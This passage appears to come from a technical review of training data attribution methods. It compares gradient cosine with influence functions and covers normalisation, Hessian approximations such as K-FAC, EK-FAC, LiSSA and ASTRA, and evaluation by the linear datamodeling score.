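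Grünefeld and colleagues tested the assumption on models small enough for sampling methods to approximate the full range of plausible parameters. In classification, the inverse Hessian barely improved on the identity. On one problem, the rank correlation with the sampled uncertainty was 0.68 for the identity and 0.70 for the inverse Hessian. They attribute this to the network's final step, which turns its output into a probability and compresses the differences between directions.

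In regression, where that step is absent, the identity did worse when the curvature was uneven. In a linear model whose Hessian eigenvalues differed by a factor of 3.2, the identity and the inverse Hessian both tracked the sampled uncertainty almost perfectly. In a nonlinear model with 97 parameters, the eigenvalues differed by a factor of 15,000, and the correlation with the sampled uncertainty was 0.73 using the identity and 0.93 using the inverse Hessian. OPT's eigenvalues differ by a far larger factor.

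Results across model sizes were mixed. On a problem with two classes arranged in rings, the identity's rank correlation with the sampled uncertainty was 0.97 for a model with 12 parameters, fell to 0.66 at about 17,000 parameters and rose to 0.87 at about one million. For networks of up to 67 million parameters, the rank correlation was at least 0.96, but the reference there was an approximation that takes less compute and treats the parameters as independent, so it can't reveal the errors that come from ignoring correlations between them. Grünefeld and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee that the trend continues to the size of language models.

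Even where the assumption works for uncertainty, it may fail for attribution. An uncertainty score has the same gradient on both sides of the matrix, so each direction adds a term that is never negative, $(g\cdot v_k)^2$ times a weight. A large gradient therefore tends to get a large score whatever the weights are. An attribution score uses two different gradients, so the products $(g_q\cdot v_k)(g_z\cdot v_k)$ can be positive or negative and partly cancel. Putting too much weight on a few steep directions can then reverse the order of two training samples or make a harmful sample look helpful.

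## What dividing by the gradient norms adds

Gradient cosine differs from the influence function in two independent ways. Setting the Hessian to the identity drops the curvature, and dividing by the lengths of the gradients, also called their norms, drops their size:

$$\cos(g_q,g_z)=\frac{g_q^\top g_z}{\|g_q\|\,\|g_z\|}$$

Dividing by $\|g_q\|$ never changes how training samples rank for a single query, because it divides every score by the same positive number. It matters only when someone combines or compares scores across queries. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) looks for wrong labels by averaging each training sample's scores over a set of clean reference samples. Without the division, a few reference samples with very large gradients can dominate that average.

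Dividing by $\|g_z\|$ changes rankings because the divisor differs from one training sample to the next. In the earlier two-parameter example, the query's gradient is $(3,1)$, sample A's is $(3,0)$ and sample B's is $(0,2)$. If we add a sample C with the gradient $(0,20)$, which points the same way as B's but is ten times as long, the dot products are 9 for A, 2 for B and 20 for C, so C ranks first. The cosines are 0.95 for A and 0.32 for both B and C, so A ranks first.

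A plain gradient step on a sample is longer when the sample's gradient is longer. If every sample instead gets a step of the same length $\delta$, the query's loss changes by about $-\delta\,\|g_q\|\cos(g_q,g_z)$, so the cosine ranks samples by how much they reduce the query's loss per unit of parameter movement.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) adapts Charpiat and colleagues' similarity measure from outputs to losses. The resulting score is proportional to $g_q^\top g_z/\|g_z\|^2$, which penalises a large $\|g_z\|$ more heavily than the cosine does. The paper then uses the cosine as a symmetric alternative.

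### Why the same samples top many lists

Samples that the model predicts badly tend to have long gradients. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) show this for logistic regression in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. The gradient for the weights of class $c$ is $r_c x$, where $x$ is the input and $r_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, minus 1 if $c$ is the sample's label. The gradient for all classes together therefore has length $\|r\|\,\|x\|$.

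With two classes, a sample whose label the model gives a probability of 0.99 has an $\|r\|$ of about 0.014. A mislabelled sample whose label gets a probability of 0.01 has an $\|r\|$ of about 1.4, which is 99 times as large. If the two inputs are equally long, the mislabelled sample has the higher dot product with the query whenever its cosine exceeds about 0.01, even if the other sample's cosine is 1.

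The inverse Hessian does not solve this problem, because doubling a sample's gradient also doubles its influence score. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits and looked up the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. Influence functions returned only 2,704 different images, and the model gave the labels of those images an average probability of 0.17. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, influence functions returned 2,279 different images, whose labels had an average probability of 0.43. Most of the top results were images that the model fit poorly, and many of them were used to explain several unrelated predictions.

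This repetition matters for anyone who wants to pay the creators of training data. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers using attribution scores to divide payments among musicians whose recordings trained a music generator. Earlier studies found that a few training samples rank near the top for almost every output, and traced this to their long gradients. Payments based on such scores would go to the same few musicians whatever the model generated.

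Normalisation removes only part of the overlap. Han and colleagues fine-tuned four music models and scored the training samples with six attribution methods, including gradient cosine. With every method, part of each sample's score was common to all the outputs. Dividing a gradient by its length doesn't change its direction, so a sample can still rank high for many queries if its gradient points in a direction that many query gradients share.

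Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, had a similar problem when they traced facts with their method TrackStar. For many queries, the top results mostly matched the wording of the question template. They addressed this by giving less weight to directions common among the queries' gradients.

### Relative influence

Barshan and colleagues derive the division by slightly changing the question that influence functions answer. They ask which sample could change the query's loss the most if the model as a whole may change only by a limited amount. They call the resulting family of scores RelatIF, short for relative influence.

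Suppose the weight of sample $z$ changes by $\epsilon$. To first order, the parameters move by $-\epsilon H^{-1}g_z$ and the query's loss changes by $-\epsilon I(z,q)$. If the parameters may move by at most $\delta$, then

$$|\epsilon|\le\frac{\delta}{\|H^{-1}g_z\|}$$

and the largest possible change in the query's loss is

$$\delta\,\frac{|I(z,q)|}{\|H^{-1}g_z\|}$$

The limit $\delta$ is the same for every sample, so it drops out of the ranking. Keeping the sign of the influence gives the parameter-relative version:

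$$\frac{I(z,q)}{\|H^{-1}g_z\|}=\|g_q\|\cos(g_q,\,H^{-1}g_z)$$

A loss-relative version limits the change in the model's predictions instead. It requires the average squared change in loss to stay below $\delta^2$, where the average runs over the training inputs with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. With the Fisher information matrix $F$ in place of the Hessian, this average is

$$\epsilon^2 g_z^\top F^{-1}FF^{-1}g_z=\epsilon^2 g_z^\top F^{-1}g_z=\epsilon^2 I(z,z)$$

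By the same argument as before, the score is the influence divided by $\sqrt{I(z,z)}$.

This version is also a cosine. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse square root of the Hessian gives the whitened gradient $\tilde g=H^{-1/2}g$. The influence score is the dot product of two whitened gradients, and $I(z,z)$ is the squared length of the sample's own. Therefore

$$\frac{I(z,q)}{\sqrt{I(z,z)}}=\|\tilde g_q\|\cos(\tilde g_q,\tilde g_z)$$

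For a fixed query, loss-relative influence ranks training samples exactly as the cosine of the whitened gradients does. In the two-parameter example, where the Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, whitening divides the first entry of each gradient by ten and leaves the second alone. The scores are then as follows, with both relative scores written as cosines:

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
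| Gradient dot product | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Influence | 0.09 | 2 | 20 |
| Parameter-relative influence | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Whitened cosine (loss-relative) | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The two relative versions disagree about A and B. Each sample's gradient lies along a single parameter, so the inverse Hessian changes only the length of the parameter shift, and the parameter-relative version cancels that change when it divides by the length. The whitened cosine keeps the effect of the curvature, because moving the steep parameter affects many other predictions and so counts as a large change to the model. Rescaling the parameters doesn't affect the whitened cosine, which is computed only from influence scores, but it does affect the parameter-relative version, which measures how far the parameters move.

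The two versions differed little in Barshan and colleagues' experiments. For the 10,000 digit images, the parameter-relative version returned 8,582 different training images, whose labels had an average probability of 0.93. The loss-relative version returned 8,776, with an average of 0.94. In another experiment, a network that sorted surnames by language of origin classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The top six names by influence were all Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Jugai". The top six by relative influence all ended in "kov", as in "Gasyukov".

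Barshan and colleagues also retrained the digit classifier without the top-ranked training sample for each of 100 test images. Removing the sample ranked first by influence raised the test image's loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 and 0.0086 for the two relative versions and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour in pixel space. The standard errors were between 0.0023 and 0.0028, so the gap between influence and relative influence could be due to chance. The difference in side effects was much clearer, as the parameters moved by 0.039 when the removed sample was ranked first by influence and by only 0.004 when it was ranked first by either relative version. On this convex model, normalisation therefore found samples with a similar effect on the test image's loss but about a tenth of the effect on the parameters.

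Heavy damping turns relative influence into gradient cosine, as Bacha and George show for the parameter-relative version. When $\lambda$ is far above the largest eigenvalue, $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$. The factor $1/\lambda$ appears above and below the line and cancels:

$$\frac{g_q^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_z}{\|(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_z\|}\approx\frac{g_q^\top g_z}{\|g_z\|}=\|g_q\|\cos(g_q,g_z)$$

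The loss-relative version keeps a constant factor of $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, which does not affect the ranking either. At damping values between these extremes, the order of two samples can change. The whitened cosines of A and B are equal at a damping of about 11.4, whereas their unnormalised influence scores are equal at about 27.3.

Bacha and George consider the approximation reasonable for large networks, where the Hessian takes a lot of computation and is often hard to invert reliably. These are practical reasons to leave out the curvature, but Klochkov and Liu's estimates suggest that the curvature isn't small.

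### Separating curvature from normalisation

Many methods that estimate the curvature now normalise too. TrackStar, by Chang and colleagues, corrects the gradients for curvature and then scales each to length one, so its scores are cosines. They describe this as equivalent to loss-relative influence, and found normalisation critical for searching a training set of 160 billion tokens. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) computes influence scores with EK-FAC and divides each one by $\sqrt{I(z,z)}$.

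Dai and colleagues also checked their selections by retraining. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not contain the phenomenon. In all five models, this reduced accuracy on the phenomenon more than removing random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points. A normalised score can therefore pick out groups of sentences that matter to the model, but the experiment did not test whether the score would have done better or worse without normalisation.

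Comparing gradient cosine with an unnormalised influence function is a poor test of the identity substitution, because any difference could come from the missing curvature or from dividing by the gradient norms. A fair test compares the gradient dot product with the ordinary influence score, or gradient cosine with the whitened cosine. Sindlinger and colleagues made the second comparison. They computed every score as a cosine of whitened gradients, which is the plain gradient cosine when the Hessian is the identity, so their methods differed only in the estimate of the curvature.

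### Do the explanations look reasonable?

The study most often cited in favour of gradient cosine compared it mainly with unnormalised scores. Hanawa and colleagues wanted to know which scores return training samples that users would accept as explanations of a prediction. They applied three tests:

- The model randomisation test compares the rankings from a trained network with those from a randomly initialised one. A score that depends on what the model has learned should give nearly unrelated rankings.
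- The identical class test asks whether the top training sample has the class that the model predicted for the query.
- The identical subclass test merges the original classes at random into two large ones and trains a model on those. It then asks whether the top sample comes from the same original class as the query, for example a cat for a cat and not a frog that belongs to the same merged class.

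The experiments used six datasets of images, text and tables. The models were logistic regressions and neural networks. Most had no more than 31,000 parameters, and the largest, MobileNetV2, had 2.2 million. Each test used 500 queries and ten repetitions. All the gradient-based scores passed the randomisation test, and gradient cosine did best overall on the other two tests.

Hanawa and colleagues traced the failures of the unnormalised scores to gradient length. On CIFAR-10, the influence function and the dot product selected almost only samples with very long gradients, whatever the query's class, even though such samples were rare. To address this, they also normalised the influence function and a related score that uses the inverse Fisher matrix. The results, in the paper's appendix, make it possible to compare the scores with normalisation held fixed. The table gives average success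 rates over the 12 combinations of dataset and model that had all six scores, which excludes MobileNetV2.

| Score | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Influence function, normalised | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Fisher version | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Fisher version, normalised | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Gradient cosine | 1.00 | 0.77 |

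Normalisation accounts for most of gradient cosine's lead. On the class test, the gap between the identity and the Fisher matrix is 0.51 without normalisation and 0.04 with it. The normalised influence function trails gradient cosine by more, largely because it succeeded only 12% to 13% of the time on CIFAR-10. With logistic regression on that dataset, the normalised Fisher version succeeded 99% of the time. The Hessian of a logistic regression is equal to its Fisher matrix, so a difference that large must come from how Hanawa and colleagues computed or damped the two matrices, and is not evidence that curvature does harm.

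Gradient cosine also has a built-in advantage on the class test, because the gradient contains the label. For logistic regression,

$$\cos(g_z,g_{z'})=\cos(r,r')\cos(x,x')$$

and $\cos(r,r')$ is never negative when the two samples have the same label, but can be negative when they have different ones. The subclass test is harder to pass this way. There, $\cos(r,r')$ alone did about as well as chance, so the rest of the gradient must be contributing something.

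Hanawa and colleagues present both as tests of plausibility, meaning whether an explanation would convince a user. Neither test involves retraining or measures causal effect. A score that ranks a mislabelled image first, or one from another class, would fail, even though removing that image may change the prediction most. This failure matters to someone who shows examples to users, but the ranking may be correct for someone who wants to predict the effect of removing data.

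Bacha and George's visual comparison has the same limitation. For one test image, they show the ten training images ranked highest by gradient cosine and the ten ranked highest by influence functions. Gradient cosine returned images that looked like the test image, while influence functions often returned atypical images that appeared to be outliers or to have high loss. They take this as support for leaving out the curvature. However, the influence scores were not normalised, which favours images with long gradients, such as outliers and high-loss images. A row of images ranked by relative influence would have shown how much of the difference was due to curvature.

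### What the division loses

A cosine measures only how well the gradients' directions match, so it no longer estimates a change in loss. In the two-parameter example, the influence function predicts that removing C would affect the query ten times as much as removing B, but the two samples have equal cosines, with or without whitening.

Normalised scores also lack a good justification for adding them up. Influence scores add up because removing a group changes the weight of each member by the same $1/n$. A sum of cosines is instead

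$$\sum_z\cos(g_q,g_z)=\frac{g_q^\top}{\|g_q\|}\sum_z\frac{g_z}{\|g_z\|}$$

Summing cosines over a group corresponds to changing each sample's weight in inverse proportion to the length of its gradient, whereas deleting the group changes every sample's weight by the same amount. For example, B and C together have the same total cosine as two copies of B, but their total influence is 22 instead of 4. The linear datamodeling score relies on sums over groups, and the effect of deletion doesn't justify adding cosines in this way. A normalised method might still do well on it if the gradients are of similar length or if the longest ones are unreliable.

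Gradient length can help identify mislabelled samples, which tend to have long gradients, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that gradient cosine discards this information. They changed 20% of the labels in a text dataset to random wrong ones and ranked the samples by how harmful they seemed to clean reference samples of each class. When they inspected the top 15% or more of the ranking, gradient cosine found errors less accurately than the other scores they adapted to use class information. They suggest dividing only by the length of the clean reference sample's gradient, which would keep a few reference samples from dominating the average while preserving the length of the suspect sample's gradient.

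However, *Influcoder* (2026) follows LESS, a method for selecting training data, in using the cosine so that samples with long gradients do not get too much weight. Gradient length is a useful signal when the user is looking for errors, but a nuisance when the user wants typical supporting samples.

For language models, dividing by the gradient norms can favour short texts. A text's gradient is the sum of the gradients of its tokens, the words or word pieces that the model predicts, and Chang and colleagues note that longer texts tend to have gradients with larger norms. Suppose the token gradients have equal norms and are at right angles to each other, and the query's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient from one name. A text of $n$ tokens that mentions the name once then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the query. The cosine is 0.5 for a text of four tokens and 0.1 for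 one of a hundred, although the dot product is the same for both. Sindlinger and colleagues blame normalisation for very short sentences among their top results, such as a bare place name and date. Adding the curvature back would not remove this weakness, because the whitened cosine has it too.

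## How full influence functions estimate curvature, and where they err

In large networks, even "full" influence functions only approximate the curvature, so the researcher must choose how much of the Hessian to keep. The table lists the common estimates in order of how much curvature they keep, from least to most.

| Estimate | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | No curvature | Everything |
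| Second moment of projected gradients (TRAK, TrackStar) | How compressed gradients vary together | Detail lost in compression |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices per layer | Links between a layer's inputs and its error signals, and between layers |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC's directions with corrected eigenvalues | Correlations between those directions, and between layers |
| Block Gauss-Newton | The Gauss-Newton Hessian of each layer | Links between layers |
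| Gauss-Newton | The whole Gauss-Newton Hessian | Curvature of the network's outputs |
| Exact Hessian | Everything | Nothing |

The second row's position in the table is debatable, since TRAK keeps some links between layers that K-FAC drops. Iterative solvers are not in the table because they never form the matrix explicitly. With enough steps, they can approach the damped inverse of the full Gauss-Newton Hessian.

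### Second moments of projected gradients

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced together with the LDS, and TrackStar both start by compressing the gradients. They multiply each gradient by a random matrix that has far fewer rows than the gradient has entries, which roughly preserves dot products. The curvature estimate then comes from the compressed gradients themselves. If $h_i$ is the compressed gradient of training sample $i$, the basic form of the score is

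$$h_q^\top\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_ih_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}h_z$$

The matrix in the middle is small enough to invert directly. Sindlinger and colleagues describe TrackStar's version as a set of separate blocks computed from both training and query gradients.

TrackStar's matrix resembles the Gauss-Newton Hessian but uses the samples' actual labels instead of labels drawn from the model's predictions. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues warn in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) that this matrix, the empirical Fisher, lacks some properties of the true Fisher.

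The Gauss-Newton Hessian and the empirical Fisher weight samples differently, as a two-class classifier shows. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to a sample's label, and let $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the network's output in favour of that label. The Gauss-Newton Hessian gives the sample's term $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ a weight of $p(1-p)$, and the empirical Fisher gives it a weight of $(1-p)^2$. For a well-fitted sample with $p=0.99$, the weights are 0.0099 and 0.0001. For a mislabelled sample with $p=0.01$, they are 0.0099 and 0.98. A few badly fitted samples can therefore dominate the empirical Fisher. The two matrices would agree on average if the labels occurred with the probabilities the model predicts.

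TRAK uses gradients of the output $f$ instead of the loss, which gives every sample a weight of 1. It treats the network as linear in its parameters near their trained values, which turns it into a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients. The training sample's term in the score is then multiplied by $1-p$, because a sample that the model already predicts well has little effect on the parameters. TRAK also averages over several trained models.

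Keeping more dimensions when compressing gradients does not always help. Wang and colleagues tested TRAK with eight sizes between 128 and 20,480 dimensions on 3,072 CIFAR-10 training images, and 512 worked best. One likely reason is that 3,072 gradients span at most 3,072 directions, and their second-moment matrix is inaccurate in the weakest of those directions.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC works on the original gradients and uses the structure of a layer. A layer multiplies its input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce the output $s=Wa$, with a constant 1 appended to $a$ to include the bias. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $\delta a^\top$, where the error signal $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$. Written as one vector, this gradient is $a\otimes\delta$, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first factor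 by the whole of the second.

The layer's block of the Gauss-Newton Hessian is the average of this gradient times its own transpose, with labels sampled from the model's predictions. K-FAC replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages:

$$G_\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes\delta\delta^\top\big]\approx\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big]=A\otimes S$$

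For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact block has about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have about 34 million. The inverse never has to be written out either. To multiply the query's gradient by the damped inverse, a program does the following for each layer:

1. It passes the training data through the network and averages $aa^\top$ and $\delta\delta^\top$.
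2. It finds the eigenvectors $Q_A$ and eigenvalues $\alpha_j$ of $A$, and the eigenvectors $Q_S$ and eigenvalues $\sigma_i$ of $S$.
3. It arranges the layer's part of the query's gradient as a matrix $V$ of the same shape as $W$ and rotates it to $Q_S^\top VQ_A$.
4. It divides entry $(i,j)$ of the rotated matrix by $\sigma_i\alpha_j+\lambda$.
5. It rotates the result back with $Q_S$ on the left and $Q_A^\top$ on the right.

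K-FAC makes this possible by assuming that gradients in different layers are uncorrelated and that a layer's inputs are independent of the error signals. Programs also usually draw only one label per input, which adds some sampling error.

K-FAC's assumption that a layer's inputs and error signals are independent can cause large errors. For example, a layer with a single weight might have an input of 2 and an error signal of 0 in half of the samples, and an input of 0 and a signal of 2 in the other half. The gradient $\delta a$ is then always zero, so the true curvature is zero, but K-FAC multiplies the mean squared input by the mean squared signal, both of which are 2, and gets 4. If the input and the signal are instead both 2 in half of the samples and both 0 in the rest, the true curvature is 8, but K-FAC still gets 4.

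EK-FAC corrects this by measuring the curvature along each of K-FAC's directions. It keeps the eigenvectors and replaces the product $\sigma_i\alpha_j$ in step 4 with the average squared gradient in that direction:

$$\Lambda_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_S^\top\,\delta a^\top Q_A\big)_{ij}^2\Big]$$

In the one-weight example this gives the correct answers, 0 and 8. In a larger layer the directions themselves may be wrong, and EK-FAC can't correct them. Convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position of an image, need two further assumptions about how derivatives at different positions relate, and Wang and colleagues found that EK-FAC did poorly on them.

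Sindlinger and colleagues left the eigenvalue correction out of their main experiments because, in their experience, it did not clearly improve attribution. However, they had adapted K-FAC to compressed gradients, which may change how much the correction matters.

### LiSSA and ASTRA

LiSSA avoids assumptions about layers. The vector $u=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_q$ is the minimum of the quadratic function $\frac12u^\top(G+\lambda I)u-u^\top g_q$, and LiSSA looks for it by gradient descent:

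$$u_t=u_{t-1}-\eta\big[(\tilde G_t+\lambda I)u_{t-1}-g_q\big]$$

Here $\tilde G_t$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, estimated from a small batch of data. The program only needs the product of $\tilde G_t$ with a vector, which it can estimate from how the network's outputs change when the parameters shift slightly along that vector.

Klochkov and Liu show that the three settings of LiSSA, which has a reputation for being hard to tune, are determined by the largest eigenvalue $\mu_{\max}$ and the trace of the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The step size $\eta$ must be below $1/(\mu_{\max}+\lambda)$. The number of steps should be about $2/(\eta\lambda)$, because each step removes only a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the remaining error in the flattest directions. The batch size should be at least about twice the trace divided by $\mu_{\max}$, because with smaller batches the iterates can be correct on average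 but fail to converge.

For language models, the batch size is measured in tokens. With damping of 5, the minimum is 30 tokens for OPT (500 steps), 50 for Llama 1 (1,000 steps) and 200 for Mistral (2,000 steps), so one ordinary training sequence per step is enough. On the image classifier ResNet-18, where the rule gives a batch size of 100, batches of 100 and 200 converged faster than batches of 10, even after Klochkov and Liu averaged ten runs with the small batches.

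Small damping is the real difficulty. By the same formula, OPT with damping of 0.01 would need about 156,000 steps. Users who stop sooner get a more heavily damped score than they asked for. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after $J$ steps is roughly equivalent to raising the damping from $\lambda$ to

$$\lambda+\frac{1}{\eta J}$$

Stopping LiSSA after 100 steps with a step size of 0.001 adds 10 to the damping. Stopping immediately usually gives exactly the gradient dot product. LiSSA has done worse than the dot product in some published comparisons, but stopping too early or using a bad step size could explain this, so these results are weak evidence about whether using curvature helps.

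ASTRA, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, uses EK-FAC to speed up the solver. If $\hat G$ is the EK-FAC estimate, the update is

$$u_t=u_{t-1}-\eta\,(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G_t+\lambda I)u_{t-1}-g_q\big]$$

If the solver starts from zero with $\eta=1$, its first step gives the ordinary EK-FAC answer. Later steps correct that answer using actual products with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Because each step is multiplied by the EK-FAC inverse, flat directions no longer converge far more slowly than steep ones. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, and one learning rate worked for all four datasets on which Wang and colleagues plotted convergence. The best learning rate for the plain solver varied by a factor of 100 across the same datasets.

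They tested ASTRA in seven settings, from small networks on tabular data to GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The reference came from 1,000 retrained models for GPT-2 and 5,000 to 10,000 for each of the other settings. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting. Its LDS was about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged the scores over several independently trained models. The gain was largest for ResNet-9, a convolutional network, where averaged ASTRA scores had an LDS of 0.6 and EK-FAC had 0.25. Both methods used the same damping, so the difference came from how accurately they inverted the matrix.

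Wang and colleagues also tested which directions mattered on two sets of small images. They projected the solution onto the directions with estimated curvature above 0.1, then above 0.01, and so on down to 0.00001. Leaving out the flat directions lowered the LDS considerably. The solvers converged first in the steep directions, and the LDS kept rising as they converged in the flat ones. The gradient dot product gives the flat directions no extra weight. But the experiment followed only one query per dataset and used a damping of just 0.0001, which makes flat directions matter more.

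### How much each approximation costs

*Better Hessians Matter*, by Hong and colleagues, measures how much is lost at each step of approximation from the exact Hessian to K-FAC. So that they could compute the exact Hessian, they trained small fully connected networks on Digits, a dataset of 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits. They used 1,617 training images and 179 queries, and varied the number of epochs (passes through the training data) from 10 to 1,000, the depth from 1 to 8 layers and the width from 16 to 128 units. For each setting, they retrained the network 5,000 times, each time on a random half of the training images.

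They also measured the error of each curvature estimate directly. If $\hat H^{-1}$ is a good inverse, then multiplying a gradient $v$ by $\hat H^{-1}$ and then by the exact Hessian $H$ should give $v$ back. The error is the average of

$$\frac{\|H\hat H^{-1}v-v\|^2}{\|v\|^2}$$

over the training gradients. Estimates with less error generally had a higher LDS. The exact Hessian was level with the Gauss-Newton Hessian or slightly ahead of it, followed by block Gauss-Newton, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

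The table shows how much each step contributes to the total error and to the total drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, for networks with 8 layers of 16 units.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS fall, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | LDS fall, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS fall, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 3% | 19% | 0% | 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to block | 7% | 13% | 13% | 26% | 8% | 47% |
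| Block to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 27% | 30% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 58% | 24% | 41% | 39% |

Most of the error comes from the last two steps, which approximate each layer's curvature with two small matrices. K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues are usually the largest single source. But a step's share of the error poorly predicts its effect on LDS. After 10 epochs, replacing the exact Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian adds only 4% of the error and causes 72% of the fall in LDS. The negative figure in the same column means that EK-FAC scored slightly better than block Gauss-Newton, even though block Gauss-Newton is the closer approximation.

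The first step lowered LDS a lot early in training. This fits the theory, since Hong and colleagues found that the part of the Hessian that Gauss-Newton drops shrank markedly as training went on. The scores of all the methods also moved closer together. After 1,000 epochs the total fall in LDS was small, so the percentages in the last column are shares of a small drop.

Deeper networks had a lower LDS with every method, and the gaps between methods were larger. The curvature between layers grew strongly with depth, which contradicts the common belief that a classifier's Hessian is nearly block-diagonal. The theory behind that belief covers only networks with one hidden layer. Each approximation's share of the fall in LDS was also unstable. In networks with one hidden layer, ignoring the curvature between layers accounted for 9% of the fall at 16 units and 47% at 32 units.

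Hong and colleagues tested only the exact Hessian and the four estimates in the table, not the identity, so their study does not show how much LDS would fall if the gradient dot product replaced K-FAC. The ordering of the estimates suggests that the identity would come last, but the drop could be large or small because LDS follows the error only loosely.

The way they inverted the matrices also limits how far the results apply in practice. Instead of damping, they dropped every direction whose eigenvalue was below 0.0001 in absolute value, inverted the rest, and tried no other cut-offs. Damping keeps those directions and gives them the largest weights. Wang and colleagues found that flat directions mattered, so a different cut-off might change the results. The networks had at most eight layers, and the study included no convolutional networks or transformers.

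### When exact curvature isn't enough

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, give the best-known evidence that influence functions can fail even with the exact Hessian. They trained small networks on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and chose the test flower with the highest loss. They removed influential training samples one at a time, each time continuing training from the existing parameters for 7,500 steps. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes in the test flower's loss was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it.

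The correlation also fell as the networks grew, from 0.82 with 8 units per layer to 0.56 with 50, and it fell considerably in networks with 8 layers. Replacing the exact inverse with a stochastic solver lowered the correlation only slightly. Most of the error therefore came from the influence formula rather than the curvature estimate. Basu and colleagues attribute much of it to the linear approximation, because the gap between the predicted and actual parameter changes widened as the Hessian's largest eigenvalue rose.

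*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) examines the same test of influence functions, which removes one sample and continues training from the old parameters until convergence, and concludes that it is not valid for most uses of deep learning. Basu and colleagues themselves found the results of retraining noisy on ImageNet, a large image dataset.

Negative eigenvalues are another reason the exact Hessian can be worse than an approximation. Dividing by a negative number reverses the sign of a direction's contribution. Damping can make this worse if it is only slightly larger than the magnitude of the negative eigenvalue. With an eigenvalue of −0.009 and damping of 0.01, the sum is 0.001 and the direction gets a weight of 1,000, ten times as much as a completely flat direction. The Gauss-Newton Hessian avoids these problems, but it drops real curvature early in training.

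The amount of damping then matters as much as the matrix. Wang and colleagues avoid tuning it by using a value from SOURCE, an attribution method that follows the effect of a sample through several stages of training. That value is about $1/(\eta T)$ for $T$ training steps of size $\eta$. The reasoning is that damping limits how far the parameters move in flat directions, as a short training run does. In the earlier two-parameter example, with steps of size 0.005, deleting sample B overtook deleting sample A at the tenth step. Damping reverses their order at a value of 27.3, which corresponds to about seven steps, so the rule is roughly right here.

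Randomness in training can also hide the benefit of a better curvature estimate. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, ASTRA's advantage over EK-FAC became much clearer once Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over several trained models. They suggest that randomness in the training run was the main obstacle when they used a single model. A more accurate inverse makes the scores fit that particular run better, while the LDS measures the average over many runs.

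### The question that damped influence answers

Bae and colleagues replied to the charge of fragility by working out which question the damped Gauss-Newton formula does answer. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are at a minimum. The proximal Bregman response is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

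The middle term pushes the loss on sample $z$ up, and $\epsilon=1/n$ corresponds to removing it. The last term penalises movement away from the trained parameters. The first term penalises changes to the network's other predictions. If $y$ and $y^s$ are the new and old outputs on training sample $i$, and $\ell_i$ is its loss as a function of the outputs, then

$$D_i=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla\ell_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s)$$

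This is a Bregman divergence, which is zero if the outputs stay the same and never negative for the usual losses. With cross-entropy, minimizing it has the same effect as training the network to reproduce its own earlier probabilities instead of the original labels.

The new objective removes two difficulties at once. When $\epsilon=0$, the trained parameters minimise it by construction, even if training stopped early. The slope of each $D_i$ with respect to the outputs is also zero there, so the part of the Hessian that Gauss-Newton normally drops is absent. The curvature of the first term is exactly $G$, and the usual derivation gives a parameter shift of

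$$\epsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_z$$

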